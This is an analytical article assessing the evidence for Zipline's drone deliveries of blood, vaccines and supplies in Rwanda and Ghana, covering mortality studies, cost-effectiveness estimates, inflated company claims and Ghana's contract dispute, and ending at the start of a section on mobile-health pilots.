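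The change in stock itself was much bigger. Hospitals on the network cut their stock of red cells from about 19 units to about seven, whether they were near a hub or far from one. They could hold less because they could reorder at any time, and 60% of deliveries were routine resupplies.

### Did fewer patients die?

Jeon and colleagues also looked at what happened to the patients. Rwanda has 51 public hospitals that are allowed to give transfusions. The researchers left out the eight in Kigali and four others that share a site with a regional blood bank. That left 39 hospitals, of which 29 had joined the drone network by June 2020 and ten had not.

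The study used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes in death rates rather than the rates themselves. Each hospital serves as its own baseline, so constant features such as a remote location cancel out. A national campaign also cancels out if it affects all the hospitals alike. A local improvement that coincided with the drones' arrival would not cancel out.

They found that the in-hospital death rate fell by 51% among women with postpartum haemorrhage and by 30% among trauma patients. Before the drones, about 3.6% of the women admitted with haemorrhage died, so the rate fell by about 1.8 percentage points. For trauma patients, the rate was about 2.1% and fell by about 0.6 points.

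Jeon and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations for this result. One was that the hospitals that got drones were improving at everything. To test this, they ran the same analysis on three conditions for which blood is not the main treatment: HIV/AIDS, acute respiratory infection, and diarrhoea with dehydration. None showed a significant change in deaths. The result for respiratory infection is the most reassuring because it rules out a fall of more than about a sixth. The other two are much weaker tests. Diarrhoea deaths could have fallen by as much as 85% without the change being distinguishable from chance.

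The method also has a known flaw. If one hospital gets drones in 2017 and another in 2019, the standard calculation partly uses the 2017 hospital as a comparison for the 2019 one, even though it already has drones. If the earlier hospital is still improving because its doctors are learning to use the service, the later hospital's gain will look too small. With many hospitals, the errors can go either way. Jeon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two newer methods that avoid this problem. One predicts what each hospital's death rate would have been, using only data from before drones arrived, and the other builds a separate comparison for each wave of hospitals. The estimated falls in the death rate were 53% and 58% for haemorrhage, and 30% with both methods for trauma.

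The result is more sensitive to how hospitals are weighted. The main estimate gives more weight to hospitals that admit more patients. If all hospitals count equally, the haemorrhage death rate falls by 3.13 points, or 88%, and the trauma death rate falls by nearly half. The weighted estimate is the better guide because a typical hospital admitted only about three women with haemorrhage a month, and at the smallest hospitals a single death can change the rate enormously.

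### Distance from the hub

The estimated gains varied with the hospital's distance from its hub. In the quarter of hospitals with the shortest flights, the haemorrhage death rate fell by 3.0 percentage points. It fell by 1.6 and 2.2 points in the middle two quarters and by only 0.4 in the farthest, which is indistinguishable from no effect. For trauma, the falls from nearest to farthest were 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 points. The falls don't shrink steadily with distance, and the estimates are rough because each group has so few hospitals. The gap between the nearest and farthest quarters for haemorrhage is a little under two standard errors, so chance might have produced it.

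The pattern is more believable because the hospitals nearest the hubs also gave more blood. Those within 15 minutes' flight each transfused about 165 more units of red cells a year and about 111 more units of platelets, which help blood to clot. Rwandan hospitals can't store platelets on site, so before the drones someone had to drive to get them. At longer distances, the changes in red cells and plasma were small or too uncertain to interpret. Faster delivery was therefore linked to more transfusions and fewer deaths where flights were short, and the abstract of *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare* recommends that planners consider clinically useful delivery times when placing hubs.

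The hospitals farthest from the hubs reduced blood waste the most, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but they're also where the drones did least to prevent deaths. A health ministry that judged the network by expired blood would count these hospitals as its greatest success.

The most likely reason is that blood arrived too late for the patients in most danger. A flight of 35 minutes or more, plus up to ten minutes of packing and the time to fetch and test the blood, takes most of the hour available in an emergency. Another possible reason, which the study does not settle, is that the distant hospitals also cut their stocks. A woman who would once have received blood from the fridge within minutes may now have to wait most of an hour for a drone, and her delay could cancel out the benefit to another patient whose blood type the hospital never kept.

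*Leapfrogging for Last-mile Delivery in Health Care* (Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the study, also examined what happened when the government paved roads to hospitals. Paving had no effect on waste, but it reduced deaths from conditions that need blood. After drone deliveries began, haemorrhage deaths fell only a quarter as much at hospitals whose roads had already been improved as at other hospitals served by drones. The published abstract no longer includes this comparison, which is a pity because it would be useful to a government deciding how to spend its money.

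The research had ties to the drone company and to Rwanda's health ministry. *Technological Innovations for Last-Mile Delivery in Health Care*, a project proposal by Song, Lucarelli and Jeon, described a partnership with the company and a plan to use its flight data. One co-author works at the ministry, and another, Jean Baptiste Mazarati, was the official who gave the 6% figure for wasted blood. However, the money came from funds at Wharton, and the data on deaths came from hospitals. The partnership is a reason to read the methods carefully, but they hold up fairly well.

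### How many lives is 51%?

The appendix also contains estimates of the number of deaths per hospital per month, and from these it's possible to work out the absolute effect. The 29 hospitals on the network add up to 348 hospital-months a year. Multiplying the monthly estimates by 348 gives these totals:

| | Postpartum haemorrhage | Trauma |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per hospital per month before drones | 0.09 | 0.47 |
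| Estimated change after drones (standard error) | −0.05 (0.02) | −0.24 (0.10) |
| Deaths a year in 29 hospitals at the earlier rate | 31 | 164 |
| Fewer deaths a year after drones | 17 | 84 |
| 95% interval | 4 to 31 | 15 to 152 |

The drones prevented about 17 deaths a year from postpartum haemorrhage, and perhaps as few as four. The upper estimate, 31, would mean that they prevented every such death. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded estimates. Jeon and colleagues also replaced the most extreme 1% of observations with less extreme values, which may hide a few deaths in very bad months.

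Seventeen is a small number because few women died of haemorrhage in these hospitals even before drone delivery. At the old rate, a typical hospital lost about one mother to it each year. Readers could easily take "51%" to mean hundreds of women. Saving 17 women a year is still a real achievement for a delivery service.

Drones may have saved more lives among trauma patients, but that estimate needs more care. Trauma admissions fell after the drones arrived, by 4.39 patients per hospital per month from about 28. This 16% drop isn't statistically significant, but it affects the count of deaths, because patients who aren't admitted can't die in the ward. Drones don't prevent car crashes, so deaths avoided through fewer admissions shouldn't be counted as lives saved by drones. If the missing patients had been as sick as the rest, their absence would account for about 26 of the 84 deaths avoided.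 Alternatively, applying the 30% fall in the death rate to the original 164 deaths gives about 49 lives saved a year. That would still be too high if the missing patients were the most badly injured, perhaps because ambulances had started taking them elsewhere.

Haemorrhage admissions hardly changed, falling by 0.06 a month from about three, so the estimate for mothers doesn't have this problem.

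The totals may also be too low, partly because they cover only two conditions. Cliffton, Zipline's chief executive, told Mark Green, a former head of the US aid agency, that 30% of Rwanda's transfusions go to children under five (Green, 2024, in *Saving Lives, One Drone at a Time*). Many children with severe malaria need blood, and if drones save them at a similar rate, the benefit could be considerably larger. The hospital records may also miss deaths. And if a hospital with a good blood supply starts treating severe cases that it used to send to Kigali, some of those patients will die at that hospital, which will make the drones look less effective.

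Adding the haemorrhage and trauma figures gives roughly 65 to 100 lives saved a year at the 29 hospitals, though the true number could be much lower or higher. The network has since grown and carries far more than blood, so the current total may be higher.

### Weaker studies and repeated figures

Few other studies have tested the effect that Jeon and colleagues reported. A 2026 preprint, *Effectiveness of zipline's drones' delivery service in improving postpartum hemorrhage (PPH) management*, reported that deaths from haemorrhage fell by 46% at 13 rural hospitals in the year after the drones came, close to Jeon and colleagues' 51%. But the researchers chose the sample deliberately and compared only the year before with the year after. With no comparison group, they could not separate the drones' effect from that of other improvements in Rwandan maternity care.

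The preprint's figures for deaths are also hard to reconcile. It reports that deaths fell by 46% and that the likelihood of death fell 11.5-fold, a drop of more than 90%. Unless statistical adjustment explains the gap, both can be true only if the hospitals recorded five or six times as many haemorrhage patients in the second year. The later group would then probably include many less severely ill patients who would have survived anyway. The preprint also reports that transfers of haemorrhage patients to other hospitals fell by 61% and that the average stay shortened from five days to three. These are plausible effects of a better blood supply, but the evidence would be stronger with a proper comparison group.

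In their 2026 review, Datta and colleagues call for research that looks beyond delivery times and compares survival, illness and healthy years of life with those under ordinary care. They don't cite the working paper by Jeon and colleagues, which does part of this and had been public for more than three years. Datta and colleagues mainly warn that drones could strain the blood supply. Drones can move blood to where it will do more good, but they don't increase donations, and more than 70 countries already collect too little blood to meet their needs. If drones make blood easier to order, demand will rise, and blood banks that were already short may run out. One of the five reviewers founded and runs a medical drone company, so the warning isn't coming from people hostile to the idea.

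Other publications have repeated the Wharton result, and a reader could easily mistake these for findings by separate teams. Three Zipline employees co-wrote an article in *Science Robotics* that, according to the University of Delaware, repeated the 2022 working paper's finding on haemorrhage deaths. *Transforming blood product logistics in Africa through drone delivery*, by Haruna of Zipline and Acker of Canadian Blood Services, cites it as a 51% result "in maternal mortality", with no mention of haemorrhage.

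### What Zipline's claims would require

A 2023 Zipline fact sheet quoted an early version of the Wharton paper as finding an 88% reduction in haemorrhage deaths, and 43 to 157 deaths averted a year. The 88% matches the published estimate that counts every hospital equally, and probably came from there. But even 43 deaths averted is too many, because at the rate before drones about 31 women a year would have died of haemorrhage in the 29 hospitals. The early version estimated deaths from the number of deliveries and the share of maternal deaths that haemorrhage causes, rather than counting them directly. To its credit, Zipline now uses 51%.

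Cliffton's description of the 51% has become broader, however. In 2024 he told Green that Zipline had reduced maternal mortality by 51% "at the hospitals we serve". Two years later, on the Sequoia Capital podcast, he described a "51 percent reduction in maternal mortality thanks to Zipline" and added, "So half as many moms losing their lives in childbirth."

A national audit cited in *Risk factors for postpartum haemorrhage in the Northern Province of Rwanda* attributed 22.7% of maternal deaths to haemorrhage, so this could be true only if the drones had also halved deaths from the other causes. Zipline also carries medicines for other complications, such as antibiotics and magnesium sulfate, so it may have prevented some deaths from these, but Jeon and colleagues did not measure those deaths.

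The national figures don't fit the broader claim either. Before drone deliveries began, maternal mortality had already fallen from 1,071 deaths per 100,000 births in 2000 to 210 in 2015, according to *Severe maternal outcomes and quality of care at district hospitals in Rwanda*, while the share of births in health facilities rose from 27% to 91%. The rate was still 203 in 2020, when 29 hospitals had joined the drone network, and fell to 149 in 2025, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda. These survey estimates are imprecise and include places the drones didn't reach, but a halving of maternal deaths between 2016 and 2020 would probably have shown up in them.

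Rwanda has about 384,000 births a year, based on the registered births in the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Rwanda Vital Statistics Report 2025* and its estimate that 92.9% of births are registered. At the 2020 rate, that means about 780 maternal deaths a year. The claimed halving would save 390 women a year, while the hospital records support a figure of 17.

Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, gave Michigan Public a lower current maternal death rate of 87, and credited policies including universal healthcare, investment in midwives, and an investigation of every maternal death. The rate in hospital records also fell from 110 to 82 in one year. allAfrica's *How Nationwide Ob-Gyn Skills Dev't Is Reducing Maternal Deaths* links that fall to a programme that placed 80 trainee specialists in ten district-level hospitals from May 2024. The programme started too late to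 explain the Wharton result, which ends in 2020, but it is a reason not to credit the drones with later changes in the national rate.

Zipline's November 2025 announcement attributed its claim of "tens of thousands of lives" saved to independent research but named no study. On the podcast, Cliffton said that some of the company's partners estimate that the service saves 10,000 to 12,000 lives a year across all its uses. Blood for Rwandan mothers and trauma patients accounts for perhaps 1% of that total.

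The estimate isn't impossible. Zipline serves about 5,000 hospitals and health facilities, so each would have to save a little over two people a year. The 29 Rwandan hospitals saved between 2 and 3.5 each. But those hospitals give transfusions, and a delivery of blood can decide within the hour whether someone lives. Vaccines, medicines and food for malnourished children would have to save most of the claimed lives, and the average health facility would have to save about as many people with them as a hospital does with emergency blood.

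Some of the evidence comes from Zipline itself. Its *Visible From Space* summarises a study of 299 facilities in Rwanda and reports that hospital deaths of children with severe malnutrition were 22% lower where Zipline delivered therapeutic food, but it doesn't give the number of children. It also reports that malnutrition admissions rose by 21% while deaths did not. If deaths stayed the same and admissions rose by 21%, the death rate would fall by 17% even if no additional children were saved. Better supplies may well have brought in children who would otherwise have died at home, but the summary gives no way to count them.

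In 2024 Cliffton also gave Green a far more ambitious forecast for Nigeria. He expected 12 new hubs there, together with the existing ones, to save 900,000 lives in five years. That is 180,000 a year, or at least 15 times what the partners credit to the whole network today. If the new hubs accounted for most of those lives, each would have to save about as many people every year as all of Zipline's current hubs combined. Nothing measured in Rwanda comes close to supporting a number of that size, though a delivery might well save more lives in Nigeria if the health system there is weaker.

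## Vaccines and medical supplies by drone in Ghana: who was reached and at what cost

Zipline opened its Ghanaian network in 2019, three years after its Rwandan one, with a wider role. The drones carry vaccines, medicines and other routine supplies as well as blood, and they serve small clinics as well as hospitals. Ghana is therefore a good place to test whether drones extend access to medical supplies.

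The service's stated purpose changed early on. In 2018 Ghana's cabinet sought approval to hire Zipline without competing bids, and the heading of its request described a service for blood and emergency medical supplies (Citi Newsroom, 2018). The launch announcement from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, *Ghana launches the world’s largest vaccine drone delivery network*, put vaccines first and gave the scale as 2,000 health facilities serving 12 million people. Britain's development secretary, Penny Mordaunt, said in the announcement that the supplies would reach "those who need it most". The contract required 600 deliveries a day from four centres for four years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Drones are helping Ghana’s mothers fight yellow fever* (2019).

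Another Citi Newsroom (2018) article reported that opposition MPs had called the $12 million contract a rip-off and a misplaced priority for a country short of ambulances and modern health centres. By late 2025 Zipline had six centres and covered about 2,000 facilities, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline (2025). It therefore kept its promise on the number of facilities, but how much those facilities gained is harder to establish.

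### What changed on the clinic shelves

After matching, IDinsight kept 107 of the 238 facilities inside the drone zones and 112 of the 184 outside them. Its staff visited the facilities between October 2019 and February 2020, then phoned them in 2021 because of the pandemic.

The survey covered 18 medical products. Over three months, clinics without drone deliveries lacked the average product on 45 days, compared with 40 days at clinics with deliveries. That is an 11% reduction, but the average product was still missing nearly half the time, partly because many clinics choose not to stock everything. For products a clinic did choose to stock, the time without them fell by three days from about 14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

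The gains were much larger for two products that can decide whether a patient lives. When someone with severe malaria came to a clinic without drones, the right drug was out of stock 41% of the time. For snakebite, the serum was missing 73% of the time. Drones cut these figures by 26 and 42 percentage points. (IDinsight calls the first of these a 37% decrease, but 26 points off 41 is 63%.)

The ordinary supply chain was already delivering vaccines. Clinics without drones were out of vaccines on 0.78% of days, against 0.48% with drones, and chance could explain the difference. When a vaccine did run out, clinics with drones restocked it in about two days instead of five. About 25% of clinics without drones had sent at least one person away unvaccinated in the previous three months, compared with 15% of those with drones, although this difference is also statistically borderline. Drones made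 no difference to how often clinics referred patients elsewhere for lack of medicines.

These results may understate the drones' effects in remote places. IDinsight drew its sample early, when more of the facilities were near towns and few relied on Zipline alone. It found suggestive evidence of larger effects in the north, in clinics without cold storage and in clinics far from a regional medical store.

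*Improving health access through drone delivery of COVID-19 vaccines in Ghana* adds some support for the idea that drones favoured remote places. Drones delivered more COVID-19 vaccines to facilities that were further by road from their regional store, and to places with less access to clean water. This is good evidence about where the drones went, but it doesn't show how many of those doses would otherwise have arrived by road.

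Zipline's public account of the evidence is more favorable. *Zipline Suspends Drone Operations Over Unpaid Bills* (Yorke, 2025) reported on a letter from the company to Ghana's health ministry and listed the results of "independent studies", including a 60% reduction in medical stock-outs. IDinsight's 60% figure is the reduction in the duration of vaccine stock-outs, and its figure for medical products was 11%. The word "independent" also needs qualification, because IDinsight's brief acknowledges funding from the Gates Foundation, while GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, counts the study among those that Zipline paid for.

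### Vaccination rates in Western North

The strongest claim that drones reached more people concerns Western North, a rural region with the heaviest rainfall in Ghana. *An impact assessment of the use of aerial logistics* (Kremer, Haruna and colleagues, 2023) reported that coverage there was between 13.1 and 37.5 percentage points higher for most vaccines than the researchers estimated it would have been without drones. It also reported that missed opportunities to vaccinate fell by 44%. Several of the researchers, including Kremer and Haruna, worked for Zipline.

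Gains that large would be remarkable for a change in delivery method. The study used difference-in-differences to compare districts that used the service heavily with districts that used it lightly. It had no group of districts without drones, and nothing suggests that the districts were assigned to heavy or light use at random. A district with energetic health managers may order more by drone and also vaccinate more children, and the estimated effect of the drones would then include the effect of the managers. The study could also underestimate the drones' effect, because the light users received some deliveries too, which narrows the gap between the groups.

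The coverage figures came from the health service's own administrative records. GiveWell's *Zipline — Desk-Based Scoping of Drones to Increase Vaccination Coverage* (2025) gives such records less weight than household surveys because they can be incomplete or inaccurate. GiveWell also found that the paper lacked detail on how the comparison worked and how the researchers measured the main outcomes.

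If clinics elsewhere in Ghana lacked vaccines on less than 1% of days, better delivery can't have raised coverage there by 20 or 30 points. Western North may be different. According to Gavi's *Faster with wings*, Zipline was the only vaccine distributor for 217 of the 415 facilities that its hub there served, and the pandemic was disrupting the ordinary supply at the time. Unreliable supply can also do more damage than the number of days without vaccines suggests, because a parent who has walked to a clinic twice for nothing may not come a third time. It seems likely that the drones raised coverage in Western North, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and the estimate shouldn't be applied to the rest of the country.

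### What a healthy year cost

*Cost-Effectiveness of Aerial Logistics for Immunization* (Ospina-Fadul, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) uses those gains in coverage to estimate a cost per DALY. Four of the nine authors worked for Zipline, which funded the study, and the other five worked for the Ghana Health Service. They studied four districts that used the drones heavily, with 17,022 infants in total. From the rise in coverage and the known efficacy of each vaccine, they calculated that the extra vaccinations prevented four deaths and 688 cases of measles, tuberculosis, pneumonia and other diseases in 2021, or 172 DALYs.

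Delivering the vaccines cost $30,251, or 27 cents a dose. Treating the prevented cases would have cost the health system $20,324, so the net cost was $9,927, or $58 per DALY. The net cost falls to $41 per DALY if the wages and bus fares that parents saved are also counted. Both figures are far below the study's threshold, Ghana's income per person of about $2,100.

Some of their assumptions were cautious. They counted only illness in the first year, although a vaccinated child stays protected for longer, and they treated every dose as an added expense when some must have replaced deliveries by road. However, their formula leaves out the price of the vaccines and the time of the nurses who gave them, both of which would add to the cost if drones led to thousands of extra vaccinations.

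The larger problem is that the 27 cents covers Zipline's own operating cost and wear on its equipment, while the government pays a fee of $88,000 a month for each centre, or just over $1 million a year. The four districts are among 19 that the hub served. If they accounted for 4/19 of the fee, and vaccines for all of that share, the cost would be nearly $1,200 per DALY. That is too high, because the same drones carried other supplies. The government's true cost per DALY lies somewhere between this figure and the one based on 27 cents, so the vaccine deliveries could be anything from excellent to mediocre value for money.

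Ospina-Fadul and colleagues also put the cost at $0.66 for each additional fully immunised child, a figure that has been more widely repeated. Zipline's *How drone delivery is enabling Ghana to protect more children for less* calls the service the most cost-effective public health intervention for increasing immunisation. The calculation divides the net cost by 14,979, which is 88% of all the infants in the four districts. For that many children to have become fully immunised, hardly any could have been fully immunised beforehand. The paper's text describes the 14,979 as completed courses of four different vaccines, so Ospina-Fadul and colleagues probably counted courses as children. For a child who had missed all four, the cost would be about $2.65, which is still cheap but four times the published figure.

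If drones had served every rural child under two in Ghana in 2021, they would have saved an estimated 198 lives. This estimate is probably too high, because it relies on that year's result from four heavy users, which may not hold everywhere.

The second cost study, on mothers and babies in the Ashanti region, used a microsimulation, a computer model that follows imaginary individuals. According to the 2026 scoping review *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, it estimated that the drones averted 130 premature deaths and 3,755 DALYs over 2021 and 2022, at $107 per DALY. The model builds on an earlier study that attributed a 56.4% fall in maternal mortality to the drones at the facilities they served. Burton's claim of 56 percent probably comes from that study.

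The absolute numbers are small. The served facilities recorded 28 maternal deaths in those two years. The modellers assumed that there would have been 64 without drones, which implies that about 36 mothers were saved, or 18 a year, close to the estimate for haemorrhage in Rwanda. The other 94 lives saved were babies, a figure the modellers inferred from increases in antenatal visits and births at health facilities, using risks from other research, rather than from a count. Some of the inputs are hard to reconcile. The modellers credited the drones with about 14,600 extra births in facilities over two years, but based their estimates of antenatal care on a population of about 11,250 pregnant women.

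As with the malnutrition figures from Rwanda, extra patients can make the death rate look better. The earlier study found a 25% rise in births at served facilities, which could lower the rate by up to a fifth without saving anyone. Daniel Kwaku Merki, who runs Zipline in Ghana, acknowledged in the Ghanaian Times' *Expand drone services to cut maternal deaths* (2026) that several factors produced the result, including how patients behaved. He said women would travel two or three hours to a clinic once they knew it would have supplies. Drones could plausibly help in this way, but the benefit would depend on how good the clinic's care was.

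The delivery cost in this model also comes from Zipline's accounts. The drones account for $131,130, and the additional care cost the health insurance scheme $444,332. If the Ashanti centre's entire fee for two years were charged to maternal care, the cost would rise from $107 to about $630 per DALY. That would still be below Ghana's income per person and near the middle of a stricter range of thresholds for Ghana, from $127 to $1,159. Families in this poor region also paid over $1 million more out of pocket for care that is officially free. Including what they spent and saved raises the model's own estimate to $378 per DALY.

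Zipline claims to have saved far more lives than these studies can account for. When the company passed a million deliveries worldwide, Starr FM's *Zipline achieves one millionth delivery milestone* reported 6,014 lives saved in Ghana through emergency deliveries. In late 2025 the letter that Yorke reported put the number at "tens of thousands", and about a week later Merki said 10,000. If all six centres had matched the Ashanti model from the start, and the drones had also saved 198 rural children every year, the total would be about 590 lives a year, or 3,800 since 2019. Emergency blood, malaria drugs and similar supplies would have to have saved the rest, and none of these studies measured that.

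A scoping review maps the research on a subject without settling how far to trust each result. This one records that the maternal study was a model, but its entry also describes chronic shortages of maternal supplies as solved, a stronger claim than IDinsight's figures would support for medical products in general. The review also includes a survey of health workers in Ghana, *Drones in healthcare logistics* by Dzisi, Patterson and Iddrisu (2026), in which 66.9% of staff reported faster emergency response. Their opinion is useful because they know how long they used to wait, but a survey at one point in time can't measure the change.

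### GiveWell's small bet

GiveWell recommends grants by how much good each dollar does, so its view helps show whether the money could have done more elsewhere. Its internal review in 2023 concluded that drones for health were not promising and were unlikely to meet its standard for funding. The reviewers thought drones could be cost-effective only where life-threatening disease is common, few people get treatment, and the difficulty of the last leg of delivery is a major reason why.

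In December 2024 GiveWell nevertheless recommended a $54,620 grant to Zipline for six months of desk research on whether drones could raise vaccination rates in the hardest places. The grant was less than the Ghanaian government owes for one centre for one month. Zipline's staff would look at flying vaccines to small health posts, sending them directly to community health workers, setting up new places to vaccinate, and bundling vaccines with other care. GiveWell reasoned that drones are an intuitive answer to bad roads, unreliable refrigeration and insecurity in places where parents want vaccines but can't get them. It also liked Zipline's interest in evaluation.

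To GiveWell's knowledge, Zipline had never run a randomised trial. From a brief look at the vaccine cost model, GiveWell couldn't tell how programme costs or the effect on disease had been estimated. It had done no cost-effectiveness analysis of its own for the grant, and doubted whether solving one part of the supply chain would be enough. It estimated a 27% chance that the work would lead it to fund at least one pilot or evaluation by March 2026. For such a small sum that is a reasonable gamble, because a good trial in a remote district would be far more useful than another model.

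### Twelve per cent and four per cent

In December 2025 the health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, said that the service was meant to concentrate on emergencies and hard-to-reach areas. A government review had found that hard-to-reach areas made up 12% of its activities and emergencies 4%. MyJoyOnline (2025) added the two and reported that only 16% of flights met the core mandate, though this sum would count an emergency in a remote village twice. Rainbow Radio's *Ghana pays $528,000 monthly to Zipline under a take-or-pay contract* (2025) describes the 12% as a share of the areas served and the 4% as a share of deliveries. Neither report gives the ministry's definition of "hard-to-reach", on which the 12% figure depends heavily.

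If the figures are roughly right, most of the flying is outside the conditions in which GiveWell thought drones could be cost-effective.

Low use raised the cost of each delivery because the contract was take-or-pay. The government owes $88,000 a month for each of the six centres however little it uses them, or $528,000 a month and $6.3 million a year in total. At the 150 deliveries a day per centre that the World Economic Forum reported in 2019, each delivery would cost about $20. Zipline reported in its letter just over 800,000 shipments since 2019, or about 10,000 a month. With all six centres open, that would be about $50 a shipment. The real average was probably lower, since the centres did not all open at once.

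The ministry said it had expected corporate sponsors to pay, but the final agreement left the whole bill to the state. By November 2025 the state owed Zipline about GH¢175 million, some $16 million according to Launch Base Africa's *Zipline Chases US Scale With Fresh $200M* (2026). That is about two and a half years of fees at the contract rate. The 2026 budget set aside GH¢20 million.

The government's debt forced Zipline to suspend three centres from 25 November, and the company chose those at Sefwi Wiawso, Krachi and Anum. Sefwi Wiawso is the hub for Western North, where the case for the network is strongest because the evidence on vaccines is most favourable there and more than half of the facilities had no other vaccine distributor. The company said its Anum team would return the stock to regional stores and help to warn the clinics.

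Akandoh also said the cargo included condoms, blood-donor cards, mosquito nets, food, adhesive tape, syringes, textbooks and school uniforms. Merki replied, in MyJoyOnline, that non-medical items appeared on about one flight in 20,000 and only alongside other goods, and that health agencies chose what to send from a list the ministry had approved. Both men could be right, because syringes and mosquito nets are medical supplies but not emergency deliveries, so a service can carry almost nothing but health goods while emergencies make up 4% of its work. But Merki gave no figure of his own for the share of deliveries that were emergencies or went to hard-to-reach places. Zipline logs every order, so it should be able to produce one.

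The majority leader in parliament, Mahama Ayariga, called the scheme a mismanagement of public funds and wanted the contract cancelled. According to headlines on MyJoyOnline's page about the company, the chair of the health committee called the service "unnecessary and an error", and a Professor Beyuo urged the government to spend the money on blood banks. Other critics preferred refrigerated vehicles and better roads. These are the right comparisons, but the studies of Ghana described here compare drones only with the existing supply system or with lighter use of drones, not with the same $6.3 million spent on vans.

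A task force later gave the minister a report on the service's effectiveness, value for money, procurement and alternatives, according to MyJoyOnline. It also compared health indicators before and during Zipline's operations, which is a weak test on its own. The ministry promised to study the recommendations, but its decision was still unclear late in 2026. Launch Base Africa reported in March that the arrears remained unsettled. In August, Merki asked the government to expand the service nationwide. The Ghanaian Times article on his appeal did not mention the debt, the closed centres or the review.

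He argued that the drop in maternal deaths could be repeated across the country. Ghana recorded about 965 maternal deaths in health facilities in 2025, so a 56.4% fall would save about 540 women a year. But the ministry's emergency programme concentrates on 11 referral and teaching hospitals, which suggests that many of the deaths happen there. More reliable deliveries to small clinics might keep some of those women from arriving critically ill, but will do little for hospitals that already have the supplies.

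### Why routine restocking may still be worth paying for

Routine deliveries can be a good use of drones, although the minister's complaint assumes otherwise. Vaccination is routine, and so is keeping clinics stocked. A clinic that already has antivenom when the patient arrives doesn't need an emergency flight, so a network that restocks well will have fewer emergencies to report. IDinsight's best results, on malaria drugs and antivenom, are also about routine restocking.

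The contract also makes routine flights sensible, because once the government has paid for a centre for the month, filling spare drones with tape and syringes costs it little more. After the United States cut its aid programmes in 2025, Ghana used the spare capacity to move more supplies, at no additional cost according to Zipline. The low extra cost is a good reason to use capacity the state has already bought, but it doesn't show that the state should have bought so much.

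Routine supplies can also wait for a van, which may be cheaper. Ospina-Fadul and colleagues estimate that ordinary delivery costs 47 cents a dose, compared with 27 cents by drone. But Ghana has no good data on the last leg of the journey, so they estimated its cost using a percentage from Zambia, and their range for ordinary delivery is 12 cents to $1.31. At the low end, drones cost more than twice as much as road delivery, even at Zipline's internal cost rather than the price the government pays. Drones probably compare much better where rain closes the roads.

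Ghana may have bought something useful under the wrong description. The 2018 cabinet request described the drone program as an emergency service, but it became a supply chain. If parliament had been asked to pay $6.3 million a year for better-stocked clinics, it might have agreed, but it would have asked how much it would cost to use trucks instead.

### What counts as "performance" in the American grant

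In the same week that Zipline closed the three centres, the State Department announced its award of up to $150 million. According to Oeil d'Afrique's *Drones médicaux Côte d'Ivoire* (2026), the American money goes out only after the five African governments commit to paying their usage fees of up to $400 million. NewsCenta (2025) described the arrangement as a new pay-for-performance model, which suggests payment for lives saved, or at least for packages delivered, but the reported condition is financial.

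This makes some sense, because donors have often built things that no government wanted to maintain, and a health ministry that signs for years of fees is showing that it values the service. But a signature is weak evidence that patients benefit, or even that the government will pay. Ghana signed in 2018 and was about $16 million behind on its payments seven years later. A stricter version would tie some of the money to stock levels or vaccination rates in named remote districts, with a comparison group.

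Several governments have gone ahead with drone delivery. On 9 September 2026, Côte d'Ivoire's cabinet approved a contract with Zipline for ten centres, up from one. The partnership lasts eight years (Whitehead, 2026, *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Eight-Year Zipline Expansion*) and is meant to bring health supplies to a third of the population (Onukwue, 2026, *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery*). In Rwanda, a company statement filed in February under the American law on foreign agents (FARA, 2026) describes plans for a third hub, at Karongi, to serve about 60 larger health facilities and 200 health posts. Zipline expects to build at least 20 centres in Africa over two years and names Ghana among the countries (allAfrica, 2026, *Zipline Hires Uber Executive to Lead Expansion Across Africa*).

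Public money will have to cover most of this. Launch Base Africa has since reported that Zipline raised another $1.5 billion and earmarked it for the United States, where Walmart has committed to 300 new sites, while the African network relies on separate government-backed finance. American shoppers pay for each delivery, and the company can close sites that lose money. The clinics in Western North that lost drone deliveries had no say in whether the bill was paid.

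## Mobile health: what happened between the pilot and the national programme

A drone hub is expensive even when idle, while a text message costs about five cents and uses existing phone networks. If any health technology can reach poor people at a price their governments can afford, text messages to ordinary phones should.

Mobile health, or mHealth, covers medical and public health work that uses phones and similar wireless devices. Some programmes send reminders, such as a text telling a patient to take a pill or keep an appointment. Others give advice, often as recorded calls for people who can't read. Others provide tools for health workers, such as an app that schedules home visits, suggests what to ask and sends the answers to the district office. *Assessing the impact of mHealth interventions in low- and middle-income countries* (Hall, Fottrell and colleagues, 2014) lists twelve uses,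 including medical tests on a phone and the tracking of medicine stocks.

According to Hall and colleagues, people began searching Google for "mHealth" in 2009, and interest levelled off in 2013. Jeffrey Sachs, the economist who directed the Earth Institute, said that phones and wireless internet would prove "the most transformative technology of economic development of our time", and Hall and colleagues report that people in mobile health believed this held for healthcare too. In *Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence*, Lester, Ritvo and colleagues (2010) reported a successful trial of text messages for HIV patients in Kenya. They wrote that scaling it up could theoretically bring "huge health and economic benefits", and calculated that it could have suppressed the virus in 26,354 more Kenyans.

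The Lancet released the results online to coincide with Lester's talk at the mHealth Summit in Washington, according to the University of British Columbia's *Text messaging improves health of Kenyans with HIV* (2010). The following May, researchers and funders met in Nairobi to form "a united front for scaling up evidence-based mHealth interventions", in the words of *A workshop report on HIV mHealth synergy and strategy meeting*.

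### 147 evaluations, nearly all of pilots

*What's wrong with the evidence for mHealth?*, an analysis by the American non-profit organisation FHI 360, counted 147 impact evaluations of mobile health in low- and middle-income countries by August 2017, more than for any other use of information technology in development. Each had a comparison that let researchers estimate a net effect. FHI 360 argues that these evaluations provide little evidence of what a national programme would achieve.

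In 92.5% of the studies, the researchers evaluated a pilot, which FHI 360 defines as something set up for the study. A research team can choose clinics that want to take part, train the nurses itself and fix the software when it breaks, while a health ministry has to use the clinics and nurses it has. People in the field call the loss of effect between a pilot and a national programme a "voltage drop".

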